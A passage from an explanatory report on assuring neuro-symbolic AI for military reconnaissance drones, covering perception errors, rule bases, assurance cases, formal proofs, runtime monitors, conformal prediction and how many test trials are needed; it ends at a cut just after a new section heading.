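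The team also ran NeuroSymLand 100 times on a small computer suitable for a drone, feeding it recorded images from the simulator. Each frame took about one second, of which the rules took 20 milliseconds. Processing the image and building the graph took most of the rest. The computer drew 12.3 watts, more than the few watts available on the smallest military drones. The team leaves real flights to future work.

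### When the rules receive false facts

Most of NeuroSymLand's failures began with perception errors. In one scene, the network labelled a paved landing area as gravel and some pipes as paved area. The system then applied its rules correctly, but to a false description of the ground. Qian and colleagues conclude that no method could reliably recover in that scene without better perception.

An error is more likely when a rule depends on several facts. Suppose a rule labels a man hostile if he is armed, out of uniform and following a patrol. If the software gets each fact right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 86 per cent of the time. The proof would still list three facts and a valid rule when one of the facts was wrong.

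One response is to apply the rules to probabilities instead of firm facts. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) does this for civil flight regulations. Its software combines the rules with uncertain maps to calculate the probability that a drone would comply at each point. Suppose a drone must stay at least 15 metres from a road and is 17 metres away on the map. If the map's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the probability that the drone complies is 84 per cent. With a standard deviation of half a metre, compliance would be almost certain.

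NeuroSymLand provides weak evidence that probabilities help. A version with yes-or-no rules succeeded in 58 scenarios, three fewer than the version with probabilistic rules. The probabilities also have to be accurate. If the network wrongly assigns a 95 per cent probability to the pipes being paved ground, the conclusions drawn from the rules will reflect that error.

When perception is uncertain, a planner can also gather more information. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, built a planner for robots that handle objects on a table. It has the robot look again when confidence is low. Their software turned 10,047 simulated scenes into statements about objects and their relations, with an F1 of 0.68. Many statements were therefore wrong or missing, even though each scene had only three to ten objects. A drone could also take a second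 look, but only if it had enough time and battery and the man was still in view.

Comparing sensors may expose errors that the network makes with high confidence. In *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) built separate scene graphs from a camera and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and checked whether the graphs agreed on the relations between objects. In a simulated street, the check revealed a manipulated position that a simpler comparison of the sensors would have missed.

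This supports DARPA's argument that relations between observations contain useful information. But Hallyburton and Pajic present their work as a feasibility study. They use data from cars and a driving simulator, and give detailed results for one scene. This is too little evidence to show how often ordinary sensor noise would cause false alarms on a drone.

### Incomplete and mistaken rules

DARPA acknowledges in its plan that rule sets often prove incomplete when something unexpected happens. It gives the example of Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge, which has tens of millions of rules but is still inadequate for many real tasks. A rule base that large also loses much of its advantage for assurance, because nobody can read all of it.

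Rules also cannot refer to things that perception does not recognise. Qian and colleagues give two examples of rules that a human operator would find natural: treat a construction zone with a crane as unsafe, and treat a school or station as unsafe during opening hours. But NeuroSymLand does not recognise cranes, schools or stations. Somebody would have to extend its perception software or supply a map before either rule could work. Similarly, a rule protecting people who surrender in battle would need a way to recognise surrender.

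Software can be dangerous if it treats missing information as permission. Kimbrell and colleagues use a form of logic that assumes a constraint does not apply unless there is evidence that it does. If the drone does not detect a person near a garden bed, it may spray. A COP built on the same principle could show a street as safe because the drone had detected no threat there, even if a building had blocked its view. The rules for a safe corridor should therefore require evidence that the drone observed the street.

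Even a short rule can be wrong. To explain their language, Kimbrell and colleagues define an unsafe location as one that is on fire and in a no-fly zone. Read literally, the rule treats a burning building outside a no-fly zone as safe. They presumably meant "or". The rule is only a teaching example, and the drone may never have used it. But it shows the advantage of readable rules, because a reviewer can quickly find and fix this mistake, while a similar flaw in a neural network's weights would be much harder to find.

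Rules about affiliation are harder to write than rules about physics, such as that a car can't be inside a wall, because carrying a rifle means different things in different places, as the armed shop guards showed. If such guards, in ordinary clothes, make up 10 per cent of the example district's 980 non-hostile entities, a rule that labels every armed person out of uniform as hostile mislabels 98 people, even with a perfect detector.

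Physical rules avoid this problem but remove fewer of the errors that matter. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the district's COP had 68 hostile labels, of which 19 were right. If physical checks removed 24 of the 49 wrong labels and one of the right ones, the share of correct labels would rise from 28 to 42 per cent. The 25 remaining errors would concern real people and vehicles in plausible places, which no physical law rules out.

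Supporters of explicit rules can reply that people can correct the rules without retraining the network. In NeuroSymLand, experts examine failures and revise the rules while the perception software stays the same. This makes it easier to see what has changed and what needs retesting. A new rule can still conflict with an old one, so the team has to rerun earlier tests.

### The case for larger models

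DARPA launched ANSR partly because it doubted that ever-larger models would meet military needs. In 2022 it called the trend toward such models unsustainable because of the computing power and data they require. It added that military users have little of either and need systems they can audit.

The prediction about sustainability looks weaker now, because developers have kept enlarging their models and the results have kept improving. Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, object to what they see as an overreliance on data, computing power and model size, but they accept that this approach has produced results. Several of them work at institutions that take part in ANSR, so they are not neutral. Deng and Li (2025), in *How large language models need symbolism*, say that the limits they describe do not mean scaling has reached its ceiling.

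A stronger argument for rules is that military data are scarce. There are many pictures of cars but little labelled aerial video of fighters and civilians in the same street, and Deng and Li argue that enlarging models works only where data are abundant. Belle and Marcus add in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that large models still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols. However, a model trained on very varied public data may need few military examples, and it may learn many everyday facts that would otherwise have to be written as rules.

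In a small comparison within the landing tests, Phi-3.5-Vision, a vision-language model, chose a safe site in 37 of 72 scenarios, far fewer than NeuroSymLand. PEACE, which also relies on a model trained on pictures and text, succeeded in 57. Phi-3.5-Vision is a compact model, so its result is a poor guide to how the strongest models available in 2026 would perform. Neither system could run on the small drone computer because both needed more than its 8 gigabytes of memory. This supports DARPA's concern about computing power, though better chips and smaller models could remove that limit.

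No public test appears to compare a neuro-symbolic system with a leading vision-language model of 2026 on the same urban search. Such a test should give both systems the same map, search probabilities and depth measurements. Otherwise, it would measure the value of the extra information as well as the rules.

Some newer systems use large language models to write the rules. OpenAI's o3 drafted NeuroSymLand's rules, and experts checked them before use. No language model runs during the landing assessment. Kohaut and colleagues use a language model to translate an operator's instructions into rules, since operators may lack the skill to write them. Those operators may also be unable to spot a bad translation, so each translation needs a separate check, such as a map of the areas that the new rule would open or close.

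### CLARA

DARPA's newer CLARA programme aims for the closer integration that the systems above lack. In the programme's introductory presentation, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) says he wants reasoning to run throughout the system, so that each conclusion comes with an automatic proof that people who are not logicians can follow. He says that attaching specialised reasoning software to a learned system is not enough.

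The plan has a 15-month phase followed by a nine-month phase. Grosof told bidders to assume a start in June 2026, so the work would run until about mid-2028. In the first phase, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. The result must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing method. Its computing time must also grow manageably as the amount of knowledge increases.

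The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. To describe every possible combination of 600 yes-or-no facts, a system would need 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities. If the facts fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, are enough. But this reduction depends on treating the groups as unrelated, which is close to the fault in machine learning described in ANSR's hypothesis. If fighters in different streets are acting on the same order and the software puts them in separate groups, it will miss the connection.

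Grosof's best evidence for rules comes from a 2015 pilot on compliance with a US banking regulation, a task that did not involve identifying people on a street from camera images. He reports about 100 times fewer false alarms than with the largely manual process of the time.

One of his military examples is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. A proof could show that the system applied the rule correctly to the objects it detected, but the rule will not protect a bus that the detector misses. CLARA also has a target for reliability on whole tasks, which counts correct decisions, including those in unusual cases. For a buyer, that target is at least as important as the one for proofs.

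## Building the assurance case

A proof that a drone follows its rules and a detector's score on a test range are useful evidence, but neither alone shows that the drone is fit to search a particular district. An assurance case connects such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes the case as claims about the system, an argument that justifies them and the evidence on which the argument rests. Without the argument, readers of even good test reports have to guess what the reports together show about the system.

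### A small case for the example district

The case starts with a top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, gives a general version: within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". For the hypothetical district, the top claim could be that the drone, within the stated conditions, labels people and vehicles well enough to cue a second look, without unacceptable risk to anyone. Four narrower claims, with invented numbers, could support it.

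| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions: the drone stays at least 2 metres from walls, trees and people | Proof about the avoidance logic; tests of the distance sensor; flight tests | A wire too thin for the sensor; a gust stronger than the stated limit |
| Keep-out zones: the drone never enters one | Proof about routes and braking; a measured limit on position error | Jammed or false satellite signals; a zone drawn on an old map |
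| Labels: the system labels at least 95% of tracked hostile entities hostile, and at most 0.5% of the others | Trials with people and vehicles of known affiliation, scored for each condition | Armed shop guards; actors who do not behave like fighters |
| COP: it shows at least 80% of entities, with data on moving ones at most 10 seconds old | Trials with independently known positions; tests on a slow radio link | Jamming; one sighting that the software counts twice |

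Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if all the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The small case fails this test because all four claims could be true and another unit could still attack based on a hostile symbol on the COP, when the evidence supports only a second look. The argument therefore needs a fifth claim, that the display and the unit's procedures prevent these labels from being used for targeting. A reviewer who asked only whether the argument seemed reasonable might have missed this gap.

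A longer example is the assurance case in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) for using ArduCopter, open-source software that flies small drones, in autonomous surveillance. The case is built around three properties. Intent means that the written requirements capture what the user needs, correctness means that the software meets them, and innocuity means that anything else in the software does no unacceptable harm. Intent is the hardest to show for a drone that labels people, because there is no agreed way to write "find out who is dangerous" as a requirement.

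Even strong evidence leaves some doubt about each claim, and the doubts add up. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75 per cent. It would be 77 per cent if the doubts were unrelated.

Vanderbilt University is developing a probabilistic framework of this general kind under ANSR. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* against combining proofs, statistics and field observations into one confidence score. They are right in the example, because a commander who reads "75 per cent" cannot tell whether the doubt concerns a wall or a civilian. Such a calculation can still help a reviewer find the weakest claim, as long as the reviewer also sees the separate figures and the assumptions behind them.

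### What can be proved

Engineers can write the keep-out claim as a formula: at every time *t*, the drone's position is outside zone *Z*. They can then try to prove it by formal verification, which uses mathematics to cover every behaviour of a model of the system instead of a sample.

A proof that the drone will stay out of the zone must account for its stopping distance and position error as well as its planned route. At 10 metres a second, a drone that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 17.5 metres to stop. If its estimated position may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the software has to start braking at least 22.5 metres from the boundary. At 5 metres a second, 10.6 metres would be enough, but the search would take longer. The proof depends on all these figures, so jamming that shifts the drone's estimated position by 30 metres would invalidate it.

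Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) show in *BehaVerify* how such a proof can include a neural network. Their simulated drone flies on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacle squares, towards goals that change at random. A behaviour tree, a branching plan that the software runs through at every step, controls the drone, and a network in the tree chooses the next move. The network receives four whole numbers, the coordinates of the drone and the goal, so only 10,000 inputs are possible. The team ran the network on all of them, stored the answers in a table and used a model checker, which explores every reachable state, to test two claims.

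The checker was run on two networks, one with 100 per cent accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95 per cent. It proved for both that the drone never enters an obstacle. It proved only for the first that the drone always reaches its goal, provided the goal isn't on an obstacle. With the second, it found a sequence in which the drone stops and never arrives. An error rate of one in 2,000 did not affect the safety claim but could end the mission, and the average accuracy would not have shown which of the two properties failed.

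The method works only if the network has few possible inputs. A grid of 100 by 100 squares would need a table of 100 million rows. A greyscale picture of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible versions, so no table could cover a camera image. Zheng and colleagues list other tools that analyse whole sets of inputs at once. For an image network, such a tool might prove that changing the brightness, up to some limit, never changes the label. That would be valuable evidence of robustness, but the network could still wrongly label a man hostile at every brightness within that limit.

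A proof also covers only the properties that someone specified. Serbinowska and colleagues used their own verification tool to recreate a drone controller that other researchers had published, then checked whether it always landed when its battery was critical. It did not, because an earlier low-battery manoeuvre could keep the controller busy and make it skip the check for a critical battery. The original specification had no battery requirements. The recreation isn't identical to the original, but the team attributes the fault to the behaviour tree itself.

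### Claims about labels

Engineers can prove, for example, that the software never changes "unknown" to "hostile" without two independent cues. Whether those cues mean that a man is hostile is a statistical question, because nobody can write a formula over the pixels that defines "this man is a civilian". Testers answer it by running trials on people whose affiliation they know.

Statistical evidence supports a weaker claim than a proof does. It can support an error rate for a population in stated conditions, but it does not show whether any particular person has been labelled correctly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a report that SRI produced for ANSR, adds that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that critical systems need, because it would take too many trials.

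They therefore recommend relying as little as possible on the learned component. Engineers surround it with guards, which block unacceptable actions and are simple enough to assure by ordinary means. Their paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) summarises the aim as "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

Simple guards work better for flying than for identification. A guard for a keep-out zone needs a reliable position and a map, and a guard against collisions needs distances, which a sensor can measure without recognising the objects. No simple device can tell a combatant from a civilian, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards often need learned perception themselves. A second network that checks the first may make the same mistakes. The most effective guard for labels may be a limit on their use, such as a rule that nobody may attack on the basis of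 a label alone.

### The assured region

In its 2022 plan, DARPA asks its teams to map where their claims hold. The assured region is the set of conditions for which the evidence supports the claims, and everything outside it is a region of no-assurance. The expected mission region is the set of conditions in which soldiers will need the system. DARPA wants the assured region to cover as much of the mission region as possible, and wants teams to measure the risk in the part it doesn't cover.

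Suppose a unit expects to spend 50 per cent of its flying hours in dry daylight, 20 per cent in daytime rain, 20 per cent on dry nights and 10 per cent on rainy nights. The trials support "hostile" labels only in dry daylight, so the assured region for them covers half the flying hours. In daytime rain and on dry nights, the evidence is good enough for a "suspect" label. If the unit accepts "suspect" instead of "hostile" throughout, the assured region grows to 90 per cent.

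DARPA calls this a trade-off between the specification and the assured region, because a system can meet a weaker specification under more conditions. The trade is legitimate only if the weaker label is still useful to the unit, since engineers could meet the specification 100 per cent of the time by having the system label everyone "unknown".

Each claim also has its own region of conditions in which it holds. On a rainy night, the proof about keep-out zones may still hold, because it does not depend on the camera, while the claim about labels fails. If a briefing slide shows a single region for all the claims, a commander might ground a drone that could safely carry a radio relay over the district, or trust its labels because its flying is well proven.

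The system must also detect when it leaves the region. A drone can measure light, rain and its height above ground, but not the share of entities that are truly hostile, which the claim about correct labels depends on. Zheng and colleagues point out more generally that some properties cannot be monitored because they depend on hidden facts or future events. The case should list such conditions separately and name the person who must judge them before the flight.

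### Monitor, trigger and fallback

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system in operation and switching to a simpler, verified behaviour when its assumptions fail. Zheng and colleagues base their version on the Simplex architecture, an established design in which capable but unproven software flies the machine only as long as certain conditions hold. For the drone, it would work like this:

1. The learned software proposes the next movement.
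2. A monitor checks the conditions on which the safety claims depend, such as distance to a keep-out zone, position error, wind and battery charge.
3. If a value crosses a set limit, the monitor triggers a response. The limit must leave enough time for the response to work, which is why the drone in the earlier calculation has to brake 22.5 metres from the boundary.
4. A small violation may need only a shield, which blocks or alters one movement and leaves the learned software in control.
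5. A serious violation causes a switch to the fallback, a simple controller that engineers have verified for a defined range of conditions. It might hover, slow down or fly back along a known path.
6. The learned software regains control only when the values are well inside their limits again. Without that margin, the drone could flip back and forth between the two controllers.

The system's response to a warning needs as much scrutiny as the monitor that raises it. In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) point out that a correct warning prevents nothing if the controller does not act on it. Their software takes a requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must "always" or "eventually" be true, and turns it into a monitor inside the behaviour tree that controls the system. The designer adds a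 response for each violation, and a model checker can prove that the tree, monitor and response together meet a specification that the tree alone would violate.

The proof doesn't supply every limit. For quantities such as a network's uncertainty, engineers have to run tests to find the value at which performance starts to collapse. Zheng and colleagues stress that a limit set this way is not a formal guarantee, even when the logic around it is proven.

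Runtime assurance can also defeat the purpose of the flight. DARPA concedes in its 2022 plan that monitoring and recovery keep a system safe, but that frequent fallbacks, which it blames on brittle machine learning, compromise the mission. If a monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trigger each second, the chance of at least one during a 20-minute search is 70 per cent. If the fallback is to land, most searches would end early even though there was no real danger. For 95 per cent of searches to run without a false trigger, the monitor could average no more than about one false trigger every 6.5 flying hours.

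A milder fallback would take less time from the search. With the same monitor, a 30-second hover for each false trigger would take an average of 36 seconds. But hovering drains the battery and makes the drone an easy target. Loosening the monitor's limits would reduce false triggers, but it would delay or prevent the response to real danger. The assurance case should therefore report the rates of both false and missed triggers, since a drone that never takes off would meet every safety claim without doing any searching.

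Landing may not be a verified fallback. A city street contains people, cars and wires, so the drone has to choose a place to land, probably with learned perception. Perception errors caused most of the failures in the landing tests by Qian and colleagues, who have not yet extended their system to moving surroundings. A landing that depends on the camera is also a poor response to camera failure. A designer could choose landing places before the flight and verify the paths to them, but people may have moved into those places by the time the drone lands.

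None of these fallbacks corrects the labels already sent to the COP. Suppose dirt on the lens starts to corrupt the drone's labels in the eighth minute, and the monitor triggers in the eleventh. The drone lands safely, but three minutes of wrong labels remain on other people's screens. Because of them, a patrol may already have changed its route, or somebody may have begun preparing an attack.

The COP needs its own fallback. The drone should stop sending new affiliation labels and withdraw all those it has sent since it last passed a check, including any sent before the trigger. Receivers would mark the affected tracks "pending" and alert anyone who had opened them. A slow or jammed link may lose the withdrawal, so labels should also expire unless the drone renews them. The system could hold the most consequential labels until the drone passes its next check, which would delay warnings but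 avoid recalling a label after someone has acted on it.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can't check labels against the truth during the flight. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), a survey of designs for such systems, notes that engineers can hardly write a correctness specification for vision, so they have to monitor indirect signs. One is the distance between a new image and the training data, usually measured on features that the network extracts. Another is the pattern of activity inside the network. The monitor stores the patterns that each class produced in training and rejects a label that comes with a new pattern. A third is the distribution of labels, since a sudden change may mean that conditions have shifted.

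If 1 per cent of familiar entities look unfamiliar by chance, the monitor flags about ten of the district's 1,000 entities. The drone can sensibly label those ten "unknown" and carry on. If the monitor flags 300, the drone has probably left its assured region, and the labels on the other 700 are doubtful too. Scaling the response to the number of flags avoids landing the drone because one entity looks unusual.

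These monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, which are not the same as errors. A monitor may flag a new model of delivery van that the network labels correctly. An image of a man with a drill may be so close to the training images of riflemen that the monitor raises no alarm. The armed shop guard raises no alarm either, because the training images include many armed men.

A change in the distribution of labels is also ambiguous. Suppose a detector usually marks about 68 entities hostile in such a district and one day marks 200. Either fighters have moved in or the detector has started to fail. The monitor can alert an operator to the change, but the operator needs other evidence to determine the cause.

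### Conformal prediction

A network that reports 90 per cent confidence may be right much less often. Conformal prediction deals with this by replacing the single label with a set of labels, chosen to contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 95 per cent. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) describes it as a group of techniques that work with any model and assume no particular data distribution.

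To set it up, engineers collect calibration examples, which are people and vehicles with known labels that played no part in training. They give each example a score:

Score = 1 − probability that the network gives to the true label

A high score means that the network did badly. With *n* examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at this position, counting from the smallest:

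Position = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 calibration examples and a 5 per cent error target, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, because 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the next person comes from the same population as the calibration examples, that person's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th when added to theirs. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the threshold.

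For a new person, the software scores each label and keeps those that do not exceed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, which means the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15 per cent. If the network gives a man 70 per cent for neutral, 20 per cent for hostile and 10 per cent for friendly, his set is "neutral or hostile". An ordinary classifier would have shown only "neutral". The larger set lets the operator see that the man might be hostile.

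The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over all entities, which is a serious weakness in a district where only 2 per cent are hostile. Among 1,000 entities, the prediction sets could include the right label for all 980 non-hostile ones and omit "hostile" for all 20 hostile ones. They would then be right 98 per cent of the time, above the guaranteed rate, while missing every threat.

The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each true label. With 199 hostile examples, the threshold for "hostile" is the 190th smallest of their scores. The guarantee then applies to hostile entities on their own, and on average the sets omit "hostile" for at most one of the district's 20 hostile entities.

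This needs enough hostile examples. A random sample would have to include nearly 10,000 entities to yield 199. With fewer than 19, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the software has to put "hostile" in every set. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest score, which depends on a single example. About one in ten calibrations with 19 examples would produce sets that include "hostile" for less than 89 per cent of hostile entities, even though the average over many calibrations is 95 per cent. Photographs of the same people are not independent examples, so 999 frames of 30 men are much closer to 30 examples than to 999.

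Calibration by class doesn't solve the base-rate problem either. With a 5 per cent error rate for each class, the guarantee still allows 49 wrong hostile labels beside 19 correct ones, the same result as the detector described earlier. Cutting the error rate for non-hostile entities to 0.02 per cent would require at least 4,999 non-hostile calibration examples. It would also make the prediction sets larger, and a COP that labels most people "neutral or hostile" is little help to a patrol.

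Ledaguenel and colleagues combine conformal prediction with background knowledge and compare several techniques by the size of their prediction sets and the computing they need. Background knowledge may lead to fewer vague sets where its rules are sound, but it cannot help where the rules are uncertain, as with rules about who carries a rifle.

The guarantee also fails under distribution shift. Suppose engineers calibrate in summer, and in winter heavy coats push the true label's score above 0.85 for 20 per cent of people. The sets now contain the true label 80 per cent of the time, but the software still reports 95 per cent, and nothing in the calculation reveals the change. A shift may leave the drone flying safely, as Zheng and colleagues note of such systems generally, yet invalidate the calibration behind a limit.

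A conformal label therefore needs a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, and it needs fresh local examples before it is used in a new city. Collecting those examples is the hardest part, because someone has to establish the affiliation of real people in a place where fighting may be going on. Actors are easier to label, but if they carry their rifles more openly than real fighters do, the examples come from a different population and the guarantee doesn't extend to real fighters.

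*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines conformal prediction with a model that predicts the aircraft's motion and a comparison with the most similar past cases, to warn of danger during flight tests. Conformal prediction may be easier to justify there than in urban combat, because engineers can check after every manoeuvre whether the aircraft exceeded a limit, whereas nobody may ever learn whether a man on a street corner was a fighter.

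### ANSR's assurance teams and current guidance

In its part of ANSR, Vanderbilt aims to generate difficult mission scenarios automatically and combine the resulting statistical evidence into assurance arguments. It also plans to extend the probabilistic framework to flight, so that the risk estimate changes during the mission. An operator could then see the estimated risk rise when it starts to rain, instead of relying on an assured region fixed beforehand. A related project, DAINS, is building a test framework and a small autonomous drone to find weaknesses before deployment.

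SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* describes TrinityNS, which combines large pretrained models, logic programming and generative AI for several types of data. The page lists SRI's ANSR funding as $5.4 million. Both institutions describe aims, but neither reports how well an assurance case for the full urban mission has held up. Their public output is more modest than those aims. SRI has published Bloomfield and Rushby's principles, and the Vanderbilt institute that runs the ANSR project produced the BehaVerify proof, which covers a grid of 100 squares with exact positions, a much simpler setting than a street.

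Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda. They want software to pass on the assumptions, uncertainty and origin of each fact with the fact itself, so that a monitor can detect when an assumption fails. They also propose assurance cases that change as new evidence arrives. If a new detector replaced the old one, the team would redo the claims about labels but keep the proof about keep-out zones, provided the new detector did not slow the braking software or otherwise affect it. They list how to combine different kinds of evidence among the unsolved problems.

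An engineer writing a case now can start from AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. For the drone, a reviewer would ask at the data stage who the 199 hostile examples were and how anyone knew. AMLAS concentrates on the learned component, so the team needs a wider case to cover the radio link, the display and the people who use them.

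JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, deals more with the organisation than with the component. A project that uses AMLAS to produce evidence about its detector must still show under JSP 936 that the right people have accepted responsibility for the risks. Neither document provides the missing data on fighters and civilians seen from the air.

### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

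Critics object that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. A team that has to argue that its drone is acceptable will look for evidence that supports this and run out of time to look for evidence against it. The loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, shows that the worry is realistic. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for so many years was safe anyway.

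Assurance 2.0 includes doubts in the case as "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be false. The team records each defeater next to the claim and has to refute it with evidence, change the claim or openly accept the remaining risk.

One defeater for the claim that the system labels at most 0.5 per cent of non-hostile entities hostile might be that the trials included no builders carrying drills. If the team then tested 500 builders and the system labelled ten of them hostile, the error rate for builders would be 2 per cent. In a district with 50 builders, that would mean about one wrong label, which the overall limit would allow. But each builder's risk of being wrongly labelled would be four times that limit, which the overall rate would not show. The team could retrain the detector, set a separate limit for people with tools or exclude building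 sites from the stated conditions.

Software can help check an assurance case for consistency. The ArduCopter researchers translate the case into logic so that a program can analyse its meaning. Such a program can find a contradiction between two assumptions stated 200 pages apart, which a tired reviewer might miss, but it cannot detect an omission, such as a failure to consider builders.

The reply is convincing only if somebody has a reason to look for defeaters. A developer who writes both the claims and the defeaters can choose ones that are easy to dismiss. Since ANSR's assurance teams also build its algorithms, the programme relies heavily on its red team to find defeaters that are harder to dismiss. A buyer can check this without much mathematics by asking which defeaters came from outside the development team and which of those led to a change in a claim. If none did, the case has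 probably not been seriously tested.

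## Testing in simulation, against a red team and in the field

Testers usually begin with individual components, because they can run a detector, for example, on thousands of stored pictures overnight. They then put the whole system through simulated missions, have a red team try to break it, and test it in flight over a real place. After each software change, they have to decide which of these tests to repeat. Simulated missions cost little to run, so most of the evidence in an assurance case tends to come from them. The value of that evidence depends on how closely the simulator resembles the district where the drone will fly.

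### ANSR's simulator

ANSR's teams train and test on HAMERITT, the Hybrid AI Mission Environment for Rapid Training and Testing. Keno and colleagues describe two main kinds of mission. In an area search, the drone looks for a target inside marked areas. In a route search, it looks along a road and a band on either side. Other, shorter scenarios have moving targets. In one, two pedestrians chase a red car, and the drone then has to follow the car and find it again whenever it loses sight of it.

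The drone may leave a search area without penalty, but a flight path that crosses a keep-out zone breaks the rules. Testers can use a timed zone to close a street exactly while the target drives along it, so the drone has to find the car somewhere else. They can also use zones to block the positions with the clearest view, which makes trees and buildings a bigger obstacle.

The first evaluation had more than 9,000 scenario variations. They differed in the drone's path, the weather and the camera noise, but all used the same suburban neighbourhood. The simulator has the location of every car, so it can score each mission exactly, which is rarely possible over a real street.

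The first tests assessed the parts separately, as DARPA had planned, which made them look better than they were. For teams working on manoeuvres, the simulator reported the target's true location as soon as the target was in the frame of any of the drone's cameras. Teams working on perception got flight paths that guaranteed a view of the target, so neither group had to cope with the other's mistakes.

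Suppose the drone gets the target into view in 80 per cent of missions, and the perception software identifies 80 per cent of targets on the guaranteed paths. If the views were equally good, together they would succeed in at most 64 per cent of missions. But on routes the drone chooses for itself, many views will be shorter or partly blocked. If identification falls to 60 per cent, the whole system succeeds in 48 per cent of missions. A buyer should therefore ask for results from complete missions.

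Some simulators produce detections without rendering images. The one described in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), for teams of drones and ground vehicles, generates each detection from the object's true position, with added noise. According to the paper, this tests how the software combines reports but not how accurate a detector is. The simulator can also show that the safety logic acts at the right moment, but not that it would survive a failure of the main computer, because the safety software runs on the same machine as the software it supervises.

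### How many trials are enough

If a system fails in a share *p* of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95 per cent confidence once that chance is down to 5 per cent:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
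| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,740. Testers have to decide how many failures they will allow before they start, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result passes can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

A system also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 0.01 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent.

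The last row of the table gives the false-alarm rate needed in the example district for 99 per cent of hostile labels to be right. Published trials are far smaller than would be needed to demonstrate that rate. The rule-based drone that Kimbrell and colleagues tested judged all ten proposed actions correctly, but its error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Qian and colleagues ran their landing software 100 times on a drone-sized computer. Even 100 perfect runs would have shown only that the failure rate was below 3 per cent.

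All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Runs in the same district share the same buildings, traffic and types of car, so a system that copes with one run will probably cope with the next. Statisticians allow for this with a correlation between 0, for unrelated results, and 1, for results that are always the same within a district:

Effective trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per district − 1) × correlation)

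If testers make 3,000 runs, 100 in each of 30 districts, the results within a district might have a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is then 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the runs are equivalent to about 275 independent trials. If no run fails, the testers can claim a failure rate below 1.1 per cent, which is 11 times the limit they wanted to show.

More runs in the same districts would hardly help. At this correlation, a district can never be worth more than ten independent trials, however often the drone flies there. The testers need more districts:

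| Runs in each district | Districts needed to equal 3,000 independent trials | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 570 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 327 | 32,700 |

If the correlation of 0.1 also held for HAMERITT's scenarios, 9,000 runs in one neighbourhood would provide about as much evidence about other neighbourhoods as ten trials. They would be much better evidence about that neighbourhood, and they are still useful for finding faults.

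The correlation between runs in the same district is uncertain. At 0.01, the 3,000 runs in 30 districts would support a bound of 0.2 per cent on the failure rate, and at 0.3 the bound would be 3 per cent. If no run fails, the pass-or-fail results cannot be used to estimate the correlation. Testers have to use something else, such as how much position error or detector confidence varies between districts. The number of places tested is more important than the number of runs, so a test report that gives only the number of runs is incomplete.

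### From simulated pictures to real ones

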